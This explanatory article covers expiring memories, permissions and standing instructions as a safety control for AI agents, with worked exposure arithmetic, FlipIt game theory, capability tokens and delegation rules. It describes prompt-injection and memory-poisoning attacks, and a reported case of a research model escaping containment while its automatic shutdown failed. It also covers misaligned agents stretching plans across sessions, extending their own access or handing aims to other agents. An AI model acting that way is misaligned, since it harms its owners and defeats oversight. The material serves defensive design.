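# Time limits on AI agents' memory, permissions and standing instructions as a safety measure

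## What an agent carries from one task to the next

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, files or code to act over many steps. When a task ends, many agents keep the facts they have noted, the permissions their owners have given them and the instructions their owners have told them to follow. This makes the next task quicker, but these memories, permissions and instructions also continue to have an effect if an outsider has tampered with them, or if the agent turns out to pursue aims its owner did not intend. One response is to set time limits, so that each memory, permission or instruction expires unless someone extends it. Computer security has long used such limits on access tokens and web certificates, but their use on AI agents' memories and instructions is newer.

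### Weights, context window and memory store

An agent is built around a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The model takes in text and produces more text, which a surrounding program turns into action. The program sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns either a reply to the user or a tool request, such as a search of the inbox for invoices. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model makes no more tool requests.

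*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a combination of the model, the program around it (the "harness"), the environment the agent acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. Nearly all time limits apply to the harness or the environment, because a model's individual weights can't be given expiry dates.

The context window holds the text a model receives at each step, and it can hold only a limited amount. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) classifies this as working memory, distinct from what the model has absorbed into its weights and what the system keeps in external storage. The context window normally lasts only as long as the session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each session starts with a fresh window and none of the earlier conversation, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Anything the agent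 has learned and any rules its user has written down must be reloaded from files.

Those files are one form of memory store, meaning records that are kept outside the weights and that the harness loads into later tasks. Context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of one) in early GPT models to 200,000 and more. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a larger window still does not replace the store, because it provides no storage across sessions and no way to delete an item or control access to it.

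An agent with no such storage starts every task without anything from earlier ones. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with an agent whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task. The distinction does not depend on how long the agent runs. An assistant that wakes once a day and reads its old notes has persistent state, while one that runs around the clock but resets after each request has none. A designer can reason about the resetting agent's safety one task at a time, because nothing from earlier tasks can cause harm if the present input is clean and the present actions are authorised.

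### An office assistant and its three kinds of state

A small firm might connect an AI assistant to its email. After a few weeks, the assistant brings a memory, a permission and a standing instruction to every new task. The memory is a supplier's account number, which it saved while handling an invoice. The permission is access to the owner's mailbox. The standing instruction, which applies to future tasks until someone withdraws it, is "never send contracts outside the company".

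At least one consumer product already combines memory, access to apps and user-set rules. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal assistants, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as able to take on ongoing responsibilities. A dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory and works in the apps its user connects (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). Users can also set preferences through Custom Rules (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).

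The three work by different routes. The mail server enforces the permission: it checks a credential each time the assistant connects, and nothing the model writes can change the outcome. The account number and the rule about contracts are only text. They have an effect if the harness loads them into the context window and the model then heeds them. (A firm could also have its mail server block contracts addressed to outsiders, in which case the rule would no longer depend on the model at all.)

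Standing instructions do not always come from the owner. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found from source code that the models in the coding agents Cline and Gemini CLI write persistent instructions for themselves, which each agent's harness loads into later sessions.

A second distinction, between grants and restrictions, applies to all three kinds and matters more. A grant is anything that widens what an agent may do, and a restriction is anything that narrows it. Mailbox access is a grant. The standing instruction about contracts is a restriction, but one such as "pay this supplier's invoices without asking me" would be a grant. Memories can shift from one role to another. Ding and colleagues describe a stored preference for fast checkout that builds up over many exchanges until it amounts to permission to skip the confirmation on a purchase. Similarly, the account number looks like just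 a fact, but it works as a grant once the assistant treats it as sufficient reason to send money to that account.

Agents also carry other state, such as lists of unfinished tasks and conditions that trigger an action. The effects of their past actions remain too, and a time limit can't undo them, as with an email that has already been sent.

### How an item stops having an effect

Suppose the firm gives the assistant mailbox access on Monday at 9:00, valid until Friday at 18:00. On Friday evening the server starts refusing the credential, and nobody has to do anything. This is expiry: the end of validity at a set time or event, with no further action by anyone. The time from issue to expiry is the item's lifetime. (For a memory, it runs from the moment of storage.)

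Suppose a thief copies the credential at noon on Wednesday. The thief can read the mail until the credential expires at 18:00 on Friday. Those 54 hours are the exposure, the time during which someone can still use a compromised item. If the owner notices at 17:00 on Wednesday and revokes the credential, deliberately ending its validity early, the exposure shrinks to five hours. Revocation is faster than expiry here, but the owner has to notice the theft, and the services that accept the credential have to be notified. If a calendar service accepts the same credential and has not been notified, the thief can keep using it there.

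Renewal extends something that would otherwise expire. For example, the owner might give the assistant another week of access on Friday. If a program renews that access every Friday without anyone checking, the access is permanent in practice, whatever the expiry date on the credential.

Decay, by contrast, is gradual. Many memory stores score each entry and load only the highest-scoring ones for the task at hand. If the score falls with age or disuse, the supplier's account number will be loaded into the context window less and less often, and eventually not at all. It may still be in the store, though, and a query that matches it closely enough could bring it back.

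Forgetting is the broad term for any process, intended or not, after which an item no longer affects the agent. Deleting a record does not guarantee forgetting, because a single memory can leave derivatives in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*. The owner may delete an account number from the assistant's notes and find it again in a summary of last month's payments. Forgetting is also difficult when a system does not keep its memories as separate entries. MemT-1.0, which Lin and colleagues mention, holds its memory as a matrix of numbers that every update modifies. Correcting a single fact there requires first working out which updates produced it, and setting an end date for that fact would presumably run into the same problem.

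Compaction makes an agent forget as a side effect. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. Anthropic's Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, calls this "lossy by design". The new summary condenses user messages, the model's own words, tool results and even earlier summaries. On Anthropic's platform, compaction starts by default at 150,000 tokens. Tool-result clearing is a gentler technique that removes only old material the agent has fetched and could fetch again, and leaves the user's messages unchanged.

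Whether the office assistant keeps the owner's rule about contracts can depend on where the owner put it. If the owner typed it into the conversation on Monday morning, it is one line among thousands when the conversation is summarized. Anthropic warns Claude Code users that instructions given only in conversation may not survive compaction. It says a rule in the project's main instruction file does survive, because the harness rereads that file from disk afterwards. A rule with the same wording, given only in conversation, could disappear without the owner knowing.

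### Clock, task, count and disuse

A limit needs something to set it off, and the choice of trigger affects both safety and convenience.

A clock-based limit ends an assistant's mailbox access at a set time, such as Friday at 18:00. This is simple to check, but it doesn't depend on whether the task is finished. The access may run out halfway through a long negotiation, or stay open for four days after the assistant has sent the only message it needed the access for.

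Access that expires when a task ends fits the work more closely. For example, an assistant might keep access only until it has answered a supplier. Someone or something must decide when the task is over, and if the assistant decides, the limit depends on its judgment. Some tasks, such as monitoring an inbox, have no end, so access granted for them would never expire under this rule.

The firm could also limit the number of uses, for instance by approving a single payment. That caps the damage per approval but doesn't set an expiry date. An unused approval could remain valid for a year, and an attacker who uses it first still receives one payment.

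Limits based on disuse remove whatever the agent has not needed lately. They suit memory because they keep the entries in regular use and clear out the rest without anyone having to choose, but use is a poor guide to safety. Lin and colleagues note that retention based on how often or how recently an agent consulted an entry may keep an attacker's entries while discarding legitimate ones. A disuse limit could also delete the rule about contracts without any attacker being involved. Months may pass without anyone asking for a contract, and a count of disuse does not distinguish a rule that has had no occasion to apply from one that nobody needs.

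Designers can combine these triggers. For example, permission to make one payment, by Friday, for a specific invoice is narrower than permission limited by only one of those conditions.

### Two threats

An agent is compromised when an outsider steers its behaviour or holds its credentials. Outsiders usually steer an agent through prompt injection. They place instructions in an email, web page or document, and the agent reads them and treats them as its own. Suppose an assistant opens a false notice that a supplier has changed banks. If the assistant resets after each session, the damage would end with that session. An assistant with a memory store may save the new account number and use it to pay the supplier's invoice to a thief the next month, after the message has been deleted. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes this route, in which an agent keeps an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference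 and applies it in a later session after the original content has gone.

Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious entries into the store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* stresses that a single successful write can influence an agent for a long time. The delay also makes detection harder, because no theft has happened when a filter inspects the suspicious email, and when a filter inspects the payment a month later, the malicious entry looks like an ordinary one from the assistant's own notes.

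OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* recounts a case that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code. A developer copied a software project and let the agent install the packages the project needed. Malicious content then moved from the project into the agent's memory and configuration, where it could shape later sessions in unrelated projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic closed this path by no longer loading user memories into the system prompt, the instructions to which the model gives the most weight.

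A misaligned agent pursues aims its owner did not intend, without any outsider's involvement. Those aims may come from the model's weights, which don't change between sessions, in which case wiping the memory store will not remove them. An agent that starts from nothing each time has to accomplish its aims within one session, but an agent with notes and lasting access can spread a plan over weeks and collect permissions along the way. It could also leave its aims for another agent to take up, a possibility that Lin and colleagues include in their survey. Unlike an outside attacker who plants one memory entry and leaves, a misaligned agent is present in every session. If it can extend its own access or rewrite its own notes, a time limit will not stop it.

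### The proposal and the main objection

The proposal is that an agent's memories, permissions and standing instructions should expire unless someone renews them. Usually, a memory stays until someone deletes it and a permission until someone revokes it, which people do not reliably remember to do. Under the proposal, an assistant whose owner forgets about it can do less over time, and an attacker who has planted something has to get in again after it expires. Zhu and Cai argue for a version of this for permissions, which they consider a different kind of risk from lasting memory. An agent that repeatedly changes live systems may encounter new policies or act on outdated assumptions, so they want it to have explicit conditions for renewal, along with revocation, budget limits, checkpoints and audit records.

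Forgetting makes an agent less useful. Ding and colleagues grant that an agent that forgets everything is safe in a narrow sense, but call it useless for the long-running work people want from such agents. An owner who has to supply the account number every month will soon doubt that the assistant is worth using. Lin and colleagues account for this in their test for a secure memory system. The evaluator sets a minimum score in advance for tasks that require memory, and it must be higher than the same agent's score with the relevant memory switched off, so a defence that discards everything fails.

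Ding and colleagues consider the objection that time limits are not worth the trouble, since most of what agents store is disposable and many agents serve one trusted user in a confined setting. They reply that this holds only while the stored items have no serious consequences, and credentials and learned policies often do. That seems right for the office assistant. It can keep an outdated note about its owner's favourite font for ever, but the same reasoning does not justify permanent access to the mailbox.

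The other half of the objection is that an agent that forgets may forget its limits, which would make it less safe. If an assistant's mailbox access expires, the worst result is an annoyed owner and a late reply. But if the rule "never send contracts outside the company" expires while the assistant still has mailbox access, it can send contracts that the rule had kept inside the company. Anyone who applies the proposal literally must either renew that rule on schedule, without fail, or exempt it from expiring.

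## How much damage a time limit prevents

An owner can choose how long a grant such as mailbox access lasts by comparing the inconvenience of early expiry with the harm a thief could do before the access ends. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate, but it depends on theft being a chance event and on expiry locking the thief out, and either assumption can be wrong.

### Average exposure

Suppose the office assistant's mailbox credential expires after seven days, and the mail server then issues a new one that someone who stole the old one does not have. A thief who copies the credential just after it is issued can read the mail for almost seven days, while one who copies it on the last evening has a few hours. A thief has access for at most the credential's full lifetime and, if theft is equally likely at every moment, for half of it on average. That average is 3.5 days for this credential,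 45 days for a 90-day credential and about six months for a one-year credential.

An attacker who plants a false memory can exploit it for the full time limit, because the attacker's own message creates the entry and the limit runs from that moment. Under a seven-day limit, a false account number stays in use for seven days. A credential is also exposed for its full lifetime if it leaks as soon as the server issues it, for instance because the agent writes each new credential to a log that an outsider can read.

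A time limit works even if nobody notices the attack. It also works when a machine stops responding, a problem Cary Gray and David Cheriton addressed in *Leases*, a 1989 paper on file servers. Computers on a network keep local copies of files to avoid fetching them repeatedly. A lease lasts for a fixed term, during which the server needs approval from the computer holding a copy before it lets anyone change the file. A crashed computer can't give approval, but the server only has to wait for its lease to run out. Shorter leases reduce that wait but have to be renewed more often.

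### Adding detection

Sometimes the owner does notice a theft. Let m be the rate per day at which the owner detects a compromise and successfully revokes the credential, so that the average wait is 1/m days. Exposure now ends at expiry or at revocation, whichever comes first. It lasts longer than t days only if the credential had more than t days left, which has probability 1 − t/T, and the owner has not yet stepped in, which has probability e^(−mt). (Here e is the constant 2.718..., and the chance of detection is the same every day.) Multiplying the two probabilities and integrating over t from 0 to T gives the mean exposure:

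(1/m) × (1 − (1 − e^(−mT)) / (mT))

For very short lifetimes, the mean exposure is close to T/2, because the credential nearly always expires before anyone notices. For very long lifetimes, it approaches 1/m, and expiry makes hardly any difference. The table gives the mean exposure in days for a slow owner, who takes 30 days on average to detect and revoke, and a quick owner, who takes one day. Both of these times are illustrative.

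| Lifetime | Expiry alone | Expiry, slow owner | Expiry, quick owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.86 |
| 90 days | 45 | 20.5 | 0.99 |
| 365 days | 182.5 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| No expiry | no limit | 30 | 1.00 |

Cutting the lifetime from a year to a week reduces exposure per theft by about 24 days for the slow owner and about three hours for the quick owner. Expiry therefore helps most when detection is slow, and a one-year limit does little for either owner.

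An average can hide the cases that matter most. A firm might catch half its thefts within about a day and never discover the other half. Without expiry, the undiscovered thefts would continue indefinitely. With a seven-day lifetime, they last 3.5 days on average, even though the firm is no better at detecting them.

The rate m includes only detection that leads to a working revocation, which detection doesn't always do. On 20 September 2026 a research model at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the run had needed fresh permission every hour,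 and an open alert had blocked that permission, it would have ended at least an hour and a half earlier, even with the shutdown failing.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, states that the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this, which also stops model output if it goes down. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the delay. Each time a job requests more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. A cache in that check can delay the effect of a halt order by up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to shorten. The software also refuses all requests by default if someone tampers with Control Room.

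This is close to a very short lease, because a job has to keep obtaining permission and stops if no answer comes. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring program decides to intervene. For the slow owner in the table, a halt that fast would hardly change the total, because nearly all of the 30 days pass before that decision.

### What renewal costs

The arithmetic so far favours the shortest possible lifetime, since it leaves out the cost of renewal. Each renewal may take up an owner's attention or interrupt the agent's work. If one renewal costs c dollars, a credential with lifetime T costs c/T per day to keep going. Let r be the number of compromises per day and d the damage in dollars for each day of exposure. Leaving detection aside, each compromise lasts T/2 days on average, so the expected daily loss is

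c/T + r·d·T/2

The first term falls as the lifetime grows and the second rises. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at

T = √(2c/(r·d))

For the office assistant, suppose that each renewal takes a dollar's worth of the owner's time, a compromise happens once in a thousand days (r = 0.001), and each day of exposure costs $100. The best lifetime is then √20, or about 4.5 days, and renewals and theft together cost about 45 cents a day. With a one-year lifetime, they would cost more than $18 a day, nearly all of it from theft.

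If a program handles the renewals at a tenth of a cent each, the best lifetime drops from most of a week to 3.4 hours, and the daily loss drops to about 1.4 cents. The best lifetime varies with the square root of the renewal cost, so a thousandfold cut in that cost shortens it only about 32-fold. The calculation assumes that the program does not also give the thief each new credential, which automatic renewal can easily do.

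For a planted memory, exposure lasts for all of T, so the 2 under the square root disappears. If each renewal costs a dollar and the other figures stay the same, the best lifetime is about 3.2 days.

Few owners will know the compromise rate r accurately, but the loss changes slowly near its minimum. A lifetime twice or half the best one raises the loss by only 25 percent. An owner whose estimate of r is wrong by a factor of ten will choose a lifetime about three times too long or too short, and will lose about 74 percent more than necessary. That error is tolerable compared with choosing a one-year lifetime, which in the office example raises the loss to about 40 times the minimum.

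Expiry may not be worth its cost if the owner detects compromises quickly. Without expiry, a compromise lasts 1/m days on average, and the daily loss is r·d/m. Substituting the detection formula into the daily loss shows that expiry improves on this only if a renewal costs less than r·d/m². With the office figures and detection taking 30 days on average, that threshold is $90, so a one-dollar renewal is well worth paying for. If the owner detects and revokes within a day on average, the threshold is ten cents, and a one-dollar renewal costs more than it saves, whatever the lifetime.

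### When the attacker chooses the moment

The discussion so far has treated theft as random, but a capable attacker can choose when to strike. The standard model is a game from *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), devised after a series of break-ins in which intruders stole cryptographic keys and stayed hidden. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password, a key or a whole computer, and either can seize it at any time. Neither sees the other's moves, and players learn who was in control only when they make a move themselves. Each player's score is the fraction of time they are in control, minus a fixed penalty per move averaged over time. Changing a password or replacing an expired credential counts as a move by the defender.

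Against an attacker who learns nothing during the game, the defender's best schedule is to start at a random point and then reset at fixed intervals. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that this beats any schedule with the same average rate whose intervals vary independently at random. Weekly resets give a thief who strikes at a random time an average of 3.5 days of access. If the gaps vary at random with an average of seven days, a theft is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so the thief keeps access for longer on average. With exponentially distributed gaps, where a reset is equally likely at every moment, the thief has access for seven days on average.

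Regular resets work poorly against an attacker who adapts. An attacker who knows the interval and learns when the last reset took place does best by breaking in again immediately after each one. The attacker then controls the resource nearly all the time, while the defender keeps performing resets that achieve almost nothing. In the earlier formula, exposure rises from T/2 to almost T in every period.

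When the intervals between resets are drawn at random from an exponential distribution, knowing when the last reset happened doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that the attacker's best reply is then to move at regular intervals, ignoring what it has learned about the defender's timing. In their experiments, the defender did even better by waiting a fixed time after each reset, then a random time before the next.

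An agent's credential may reveal more than FlipIt's adaptive attacker can learn. Issuers often write the expiry date into the credential, so a thief who copies it knows exactly when they will need to steal another, and random lifetimes would not help. Instead, the owner would have to replace credentials at unannounced times before the expiry date, and the mail server would have to reject the old ones immediately.

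FlipIt also shows how frequent resets can deter attackers, an effect the cost formula misses because it holds the compromise rate fixed. Suppose mailbox access is worth $100 a day to a thief and each break-in costs $500. If resets come every seven days, a thief who breaks in right after one can take in up to $700. Resetting every four days limits that to $400, which is less than the break-in costs. In the game, a defender who moves fast enough can make the attacker give up, though this is worthwhile only if the defender's moves cost much less than the attacker's. When both sides move at regular intervals, the side with the higher cost per move scores zero at equilibrium. Cheap resets are therefore worth more than the office example suggests, as long as the attacker has to pay for each new break-in.

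Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012), some of whom had helped invent the game, applied these lessons to password policies, key rotation, checks on cloud providers and refreshing virtual machines (computers simulated in software, which an owner can wipe and restart from a clean copy).

### Access that outlasts the credential

Both the formulas and the game assume that a reset removes the intruder completely. This requires a system that checks the expiry date whenever the agent acts. If the mail server checks the assistant's credential only at the start of a connection, a thief who connects on Friday afternoon and stays connected can keep reading after 18:00. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes checks at every step of an agent's work. In this design, an agent can use only unexpired permissions that everyone above it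 in the chain of delegation also holds. This limits what a compromised agent can do, but the agent can still misuse any permission that remains valid.

An intruder may also use a stolen credential to set up access that outlasts it. A thief in the office mailbox could add a rule that forwards every message to an outside address, and the forwarding would continue after the credential expired. Suppose one theft in ten leaves behind a rule like this, and the owner takes 30 days on average to find and remove it. With a seven-day credential lifetime, mean exposure rises from 3.2 days to 5.9. Three of those 5.9 days come from the forwarding rules, and shortening the credential's lifetime would not reduce them.

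Several credentials can have a similar effect. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extended the game from one resource to several, because real systems usually offer an attacker more than one target. If a thief copies three seven-day credentials, each sufficient to read the firm's mail and each issued at a different random time, the thief keeps access until the last one expires, after 5.25 days on average. If the thief needs all three at once, access ends when the first one expires, after 1.75 days on average. Giving an agent several overlapping ways to reach the same data therefore reduces the benefit of a short lifetime, while requiring several permissions for one action increases it.

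### Harm done at once

The cost formula also assumes that damage grows by d dollars for each day of exposure. Some attacks do more damage per day as they go on, because the intruder learns how the firm works and reaches more of its systems. If damage grows with the square of the time, the average loss per theft is proportional to T²/3, so halving the lifetime cuts the loss to a quarter rather than half, and the formula understates the value of time limits.

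Other attacks do their damage immediately. Copying a small firm's mailbox might take five minutes. Even if the credential lasted only an hour and the thief stole it at a random point in that hour, there would be only about an 8 percent chance that it expired before the copying finished. Otherwise, the thief would copy the whole mailbox, and the expiry would protect only mail that arrived later.

Such harm can be included by adding a fixed amount s to the cost of each compromise. The expected daily loss becomes c/T + r·(s + d·T/2). Since s does not depend on T, the best lifetime stays the same, but it prevents a smaller share of the damage. With d at $100 a day and no immediate harm, cutting the lifetime from a year to 4.5 days reduces the average damage per theft by 99 percent, from $18,250 to about $225. If each theft also does $5,000 of immediate harm, the average falls by 78 percent, from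 $23,250 to about $5,225. With $100,000 of immediate harm, it falls by only 15 percent.

AI agents can also shorten the time an attack takes. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. They went through third-party sales, HR and IT software, under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's draft report lists salary and job-offer information, meeting transcripts and internal messages among the data the agents reached. Anthropic confirmed limited access, disputed how serious it was, and said it had cut the agents off the same day, after its monitoring flagged some of their activity. By this account, Anthropic detected the agents and revoked their access within a day, but they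 had already reached the data.

The 12 hours are how long it took to get in, and neither company has named the software or the flaws involved, so it is unclear whether shorter-lived credentials would have made any difference. The figure does give a sense of how quickly an intruder could return. If expiry shuts an attacker out every seven days, the original flaw stays open, and getting back in takes 12 hours each time, the attacker has access for 156 of the week's 168 hours, or 93 percent of the time. With daily expiry, the share falls to half. Both percentages are probably too low, since an attacker who already knows the way in would need much less than 12 hours the second time.

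Expiry can stop even sudden harm if there is a delay between the compromise and its use. A credential may sit in a stolen backup for 30 days before anyone tries it. If it had a seven-day lifetime, it will have expired by then. If it leaked at a random moment in a 90-day lifetime, it has a two-in-three chance of still working, and with a one-year lifetime the chance is 92 percent. The planted account number also does no harm until the supplier's next invoice arrives. If that is three weeks away, a memory that expires after seven days will be gone before the assistant can pay the thief.

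Where there is no such delay, a shorter lifetime prevents little damage. A stolen credential that allows any document to be sent to anyone is dangerous in its first minute, and even OpenAI's 35 seconds would leave an agent time to send an email. The owner has to limit what the credential allows as well as how long it lasts. If it only allows one named document to be sent to one recipient, a thief who acts immediately can still do little with it.

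## Permissions that expire: capability tokens and task-bound access

A capability token is a signed, unforgeable record that specifies what its holder may do, to what, how many times and until when. For example, a token might let an agent send one named document to one recipient. Most agents work with much broader credentials. The office assistant's mailbox credential covers every message for a week, so an outsider who hijacks the assistant with a malicious email can use all of that access without stealing the credential. Tests on agents suggest that most of the protection comes from limits other than time.

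### One payment, step by step

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a fresh token for each tool request. In the paper's banking example, the agent has no lasting permission to send money. To pay a bill, it proposes the payment and gives a purpose from a fixed list. A separate program, the policy engine, then decides whether to issue a token, using rules that a person wrote beforehand and that the model cannot change.

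The engine issues the token only if seven conditions hold. The agent must not be in quarantine, the tool must be in the engine's catalogue, and the rules must allow the stated purpose for that tool. A trusted source, such as the user's request, must support the recipient's name; a document the agent has read is not enough on its own. The agent's trust score, which runs from 0 to 1, must be at least 0.8. The agent must already hold a valid token for checking the balance, and the new token must not complete a forbidden combination with the agent's other tokens.

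A token for a payment requested at 9:00 would contain roughly this:

| Field | Content in the payment example |
|---|---|
| Agent and session | The one agent and session that may use the token |
| Action and resource | Write; bank transfers |
| Purpose | Pay a bill |
| Issue time and expiry | 9:00:00 and 9:00:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites and exclusions | Balance check; no other financial write |
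| Record-keeping | Token number, trust score at issue, link to the audit log |

The engine signs these fields with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm, without contacting the engine, that the engine wrote them and that nobody has altered them since. If the agent changed 9:00:30 to 10:00:00, the signature would no longer match.

The agent then presents the token to a gateway in front of the bank's tools. The gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, and that the agent, action and resource match the request. It also checks how much of the call budget is left. The gateway has to keep track of that number itself, because it changes with use and the signature can't cover it.

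At 9:00:30 the gateway starts refusing the token. An agent that still has a bill to pay must ask for a new one, and the engine checks all seven conditions again. A short lifetime therefore limits theft and also forces a fresh decision. The agent's trust score may have dropped in the meantime. Each refused request or suspicious call cuts the score by 30 percent, while each normal outcome closes 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1. An agent that starts at the default 0.8 falls to 0.56 after one refused request or suspicious call, and would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could pay a bill again. After three suspicious events in a row the score is 0.274, and the engine revokes everything the agent holds and quarantines it.

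### How much of the protection comes from expiry

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two sets of simulated tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions in material the agent reads. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

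| Test and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in clean tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 |

These are large reductions with a moderate downside, but each figure comes from a single run. Both benchmarks also date from 2024, so they include no attacks designed to get around AgentCap. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o only required the agent to write a false answer, which no check on tool use can stop. Others exploited details that the policy left unprotected.

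Little of the protection seems to come from expiry. In a smaller scripted scenario, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared the full system with a version that had only a lifetime and a call budget. The full system blocked all three malicious calls. The reduced version admitted eight calls before its budget ran out, because a hijacked agent acts while its token is still valid, and expiry applies equally to the owner's payments and the attacker's. The full system can distinguish them by checking where the recipient's name came from. The tests don't compare a 30-second lifetime with an hour-long one, so they don't measure how much the short lifetime adds to the other checks.

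The protection also depends on who writes the policy. The experimenters wrote one by hand for each domain. Progent, a rival system in which the model generates the policy at run time, completed 68 percent of clean AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o, against 78 percent for AgentCap, partly because its policies blocked legitimate requests they did not cover. Issuing and checking a token each took AgentCap less than a fifth of a millisecond, so computing time is not an obstacle.

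### Passing a permission to another agent

Agents often divide a job among other agents, which then need their own permissions. If each agent could set its own expiry date, one whose access was about to end could get around its time limit by passing that access to a helper for another year.

Tallam's five-plane architecture, in which an agent can use only what everyone above it also holds, treats this as a formal rule. Let τᵢ be the time-to-live of a permission at step i of the chain. Then

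τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

A helper's permission cannot last longer than its parent's. The system treats any policy that breaks this rule as malformed and rejects it, so no setting can allow an exception.

Suppose the office assistant acts as a coordinator and passes work to an invoice agent, which in turn uses a summary agent.

| Agent | Receives access at | Permission | Time-to-live | Own clock runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
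| Coordinator | 9:00 | Read and send mail | 60 minutes | 10:00 |
| Invoice agent | 9:20 | Read mail | 30 minutes | 9:50 |
| Summary agent | 9:30 | Read mail | 30 minutes | 10:00 |

Every step obeys the rule, since 30 is no more than 30 and 30 is less than 60. Even so, the summary agent's clock runs ten minutes past that of the invoice agent, because time-to-live is a duration and the summary agent's started later. A further step in Tallam's design closes this gap. Before each action, the system deletes expired permissions from every agent's set and keeps only what all the sets have in common:

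K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

At 9:50 the invoice agent's "read mail" permission expires. This also removes it from K*, so the summary agent loses access at the same moment. The chain ends at the earliest of its expiry times. The summary agent could never send mail, because the invoice agent above it couldn't either.

AgentCap compares the expiry times themselves, so it would refuse to create the summary agent's token with a 10:00 expiry. A child token must also keep its parent's action and resource, have a call budget no larger than its parent's, and allow fewer further hand-offs. The banking policy sets the maximum delegation depth at three.

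Tallam's architecture allows no permanent permissions. If a job runs for months, a controller has to grant access again at intervals, and each new grant goes into the audit log. A trial implementation computed the right permissions for 5,000 random chains and rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission the parent lacked. The trial simulated the agents and the systems they acted on, so the architecture remains untested with a live agent.

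A time limit still holds when an agent delegates to several helpers, but a quantity limit may not. If the parent agent's access ends at 9:50, all its helpers stop by 9:50, however many there are. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may also buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the owner gets two items. Checking each helper's limit only against the parent's does not prevent this. The helpers need a shared count, and each has to reserve its purchase in that count before buying.

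### Macaroons

The idea of a token that its holder can narrow without asking the issuer comes largely from macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. The name is a play on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser. A macaroon carries a list of restrictions in plain text and one signature, and whoever holds it can add a restriction and compute a new signature from the old one:

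sig₀ = HMAC(secret, "request 123")

sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "read mail only")

sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "expires 9:50")

HMAC is a standard function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The holder passes on the list and only the latest signature, sig₂. To delete "expires 9:50", a recipient would need sig₁, which can't be worked out from sig₂. Adding "expires 11:00" wouldn't help either, because every restriction must hold, including the earlier time. To check the token, the issuer recomputes the chain from its secret and compares the result with the token's signature.

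*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) builds a system of cooperating agents on macaroons. Adding a restriction took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 milliseconds using OAuth token exchange, a widely used standard under which an agent must ask a central server for each narrower token. The difference hardly matters for now, because a complete request took 10.8 seconds on average over ten runs, and the language models accounted for about ten of those seconds. It could matter in a system where large numbers of fast agents delegate to one another.

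In CAPMAS, only the issuer has the secret, so a service must still consult the issuer before it acts. This adds a network request but makes revocation immediate, which would not be possible with a signature that anyone could check. Veski and colleagues assume that the program around each model is honest, even if the model makes mistakes or follows an injected instruction. A malicious agent could insert the name of a more privileged agent into the chain. They propose defences against this but do not include them in the main design.

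### The refresh token behind the access token

Most services that agents connect to use OAuth rather than AgentCap or macaroons. OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask a user to let one app access another. The app usually gets an access token, which often lasts about an hour, and a refresh token, which can last for months or until someone revokes it. When the access token expires, the app uses the refresh token to get a new access token without the user logging in again.

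A thief who steals only the one-hour access token can use it for half an hour on average. The refresh token lets a thief keep obtaining new access tokens, which is why the trade site NHIMG treats it as a means of staying inside a system. The exposure then lasts as long as the refresh token does, so the one-hour limit gives almost no protection.

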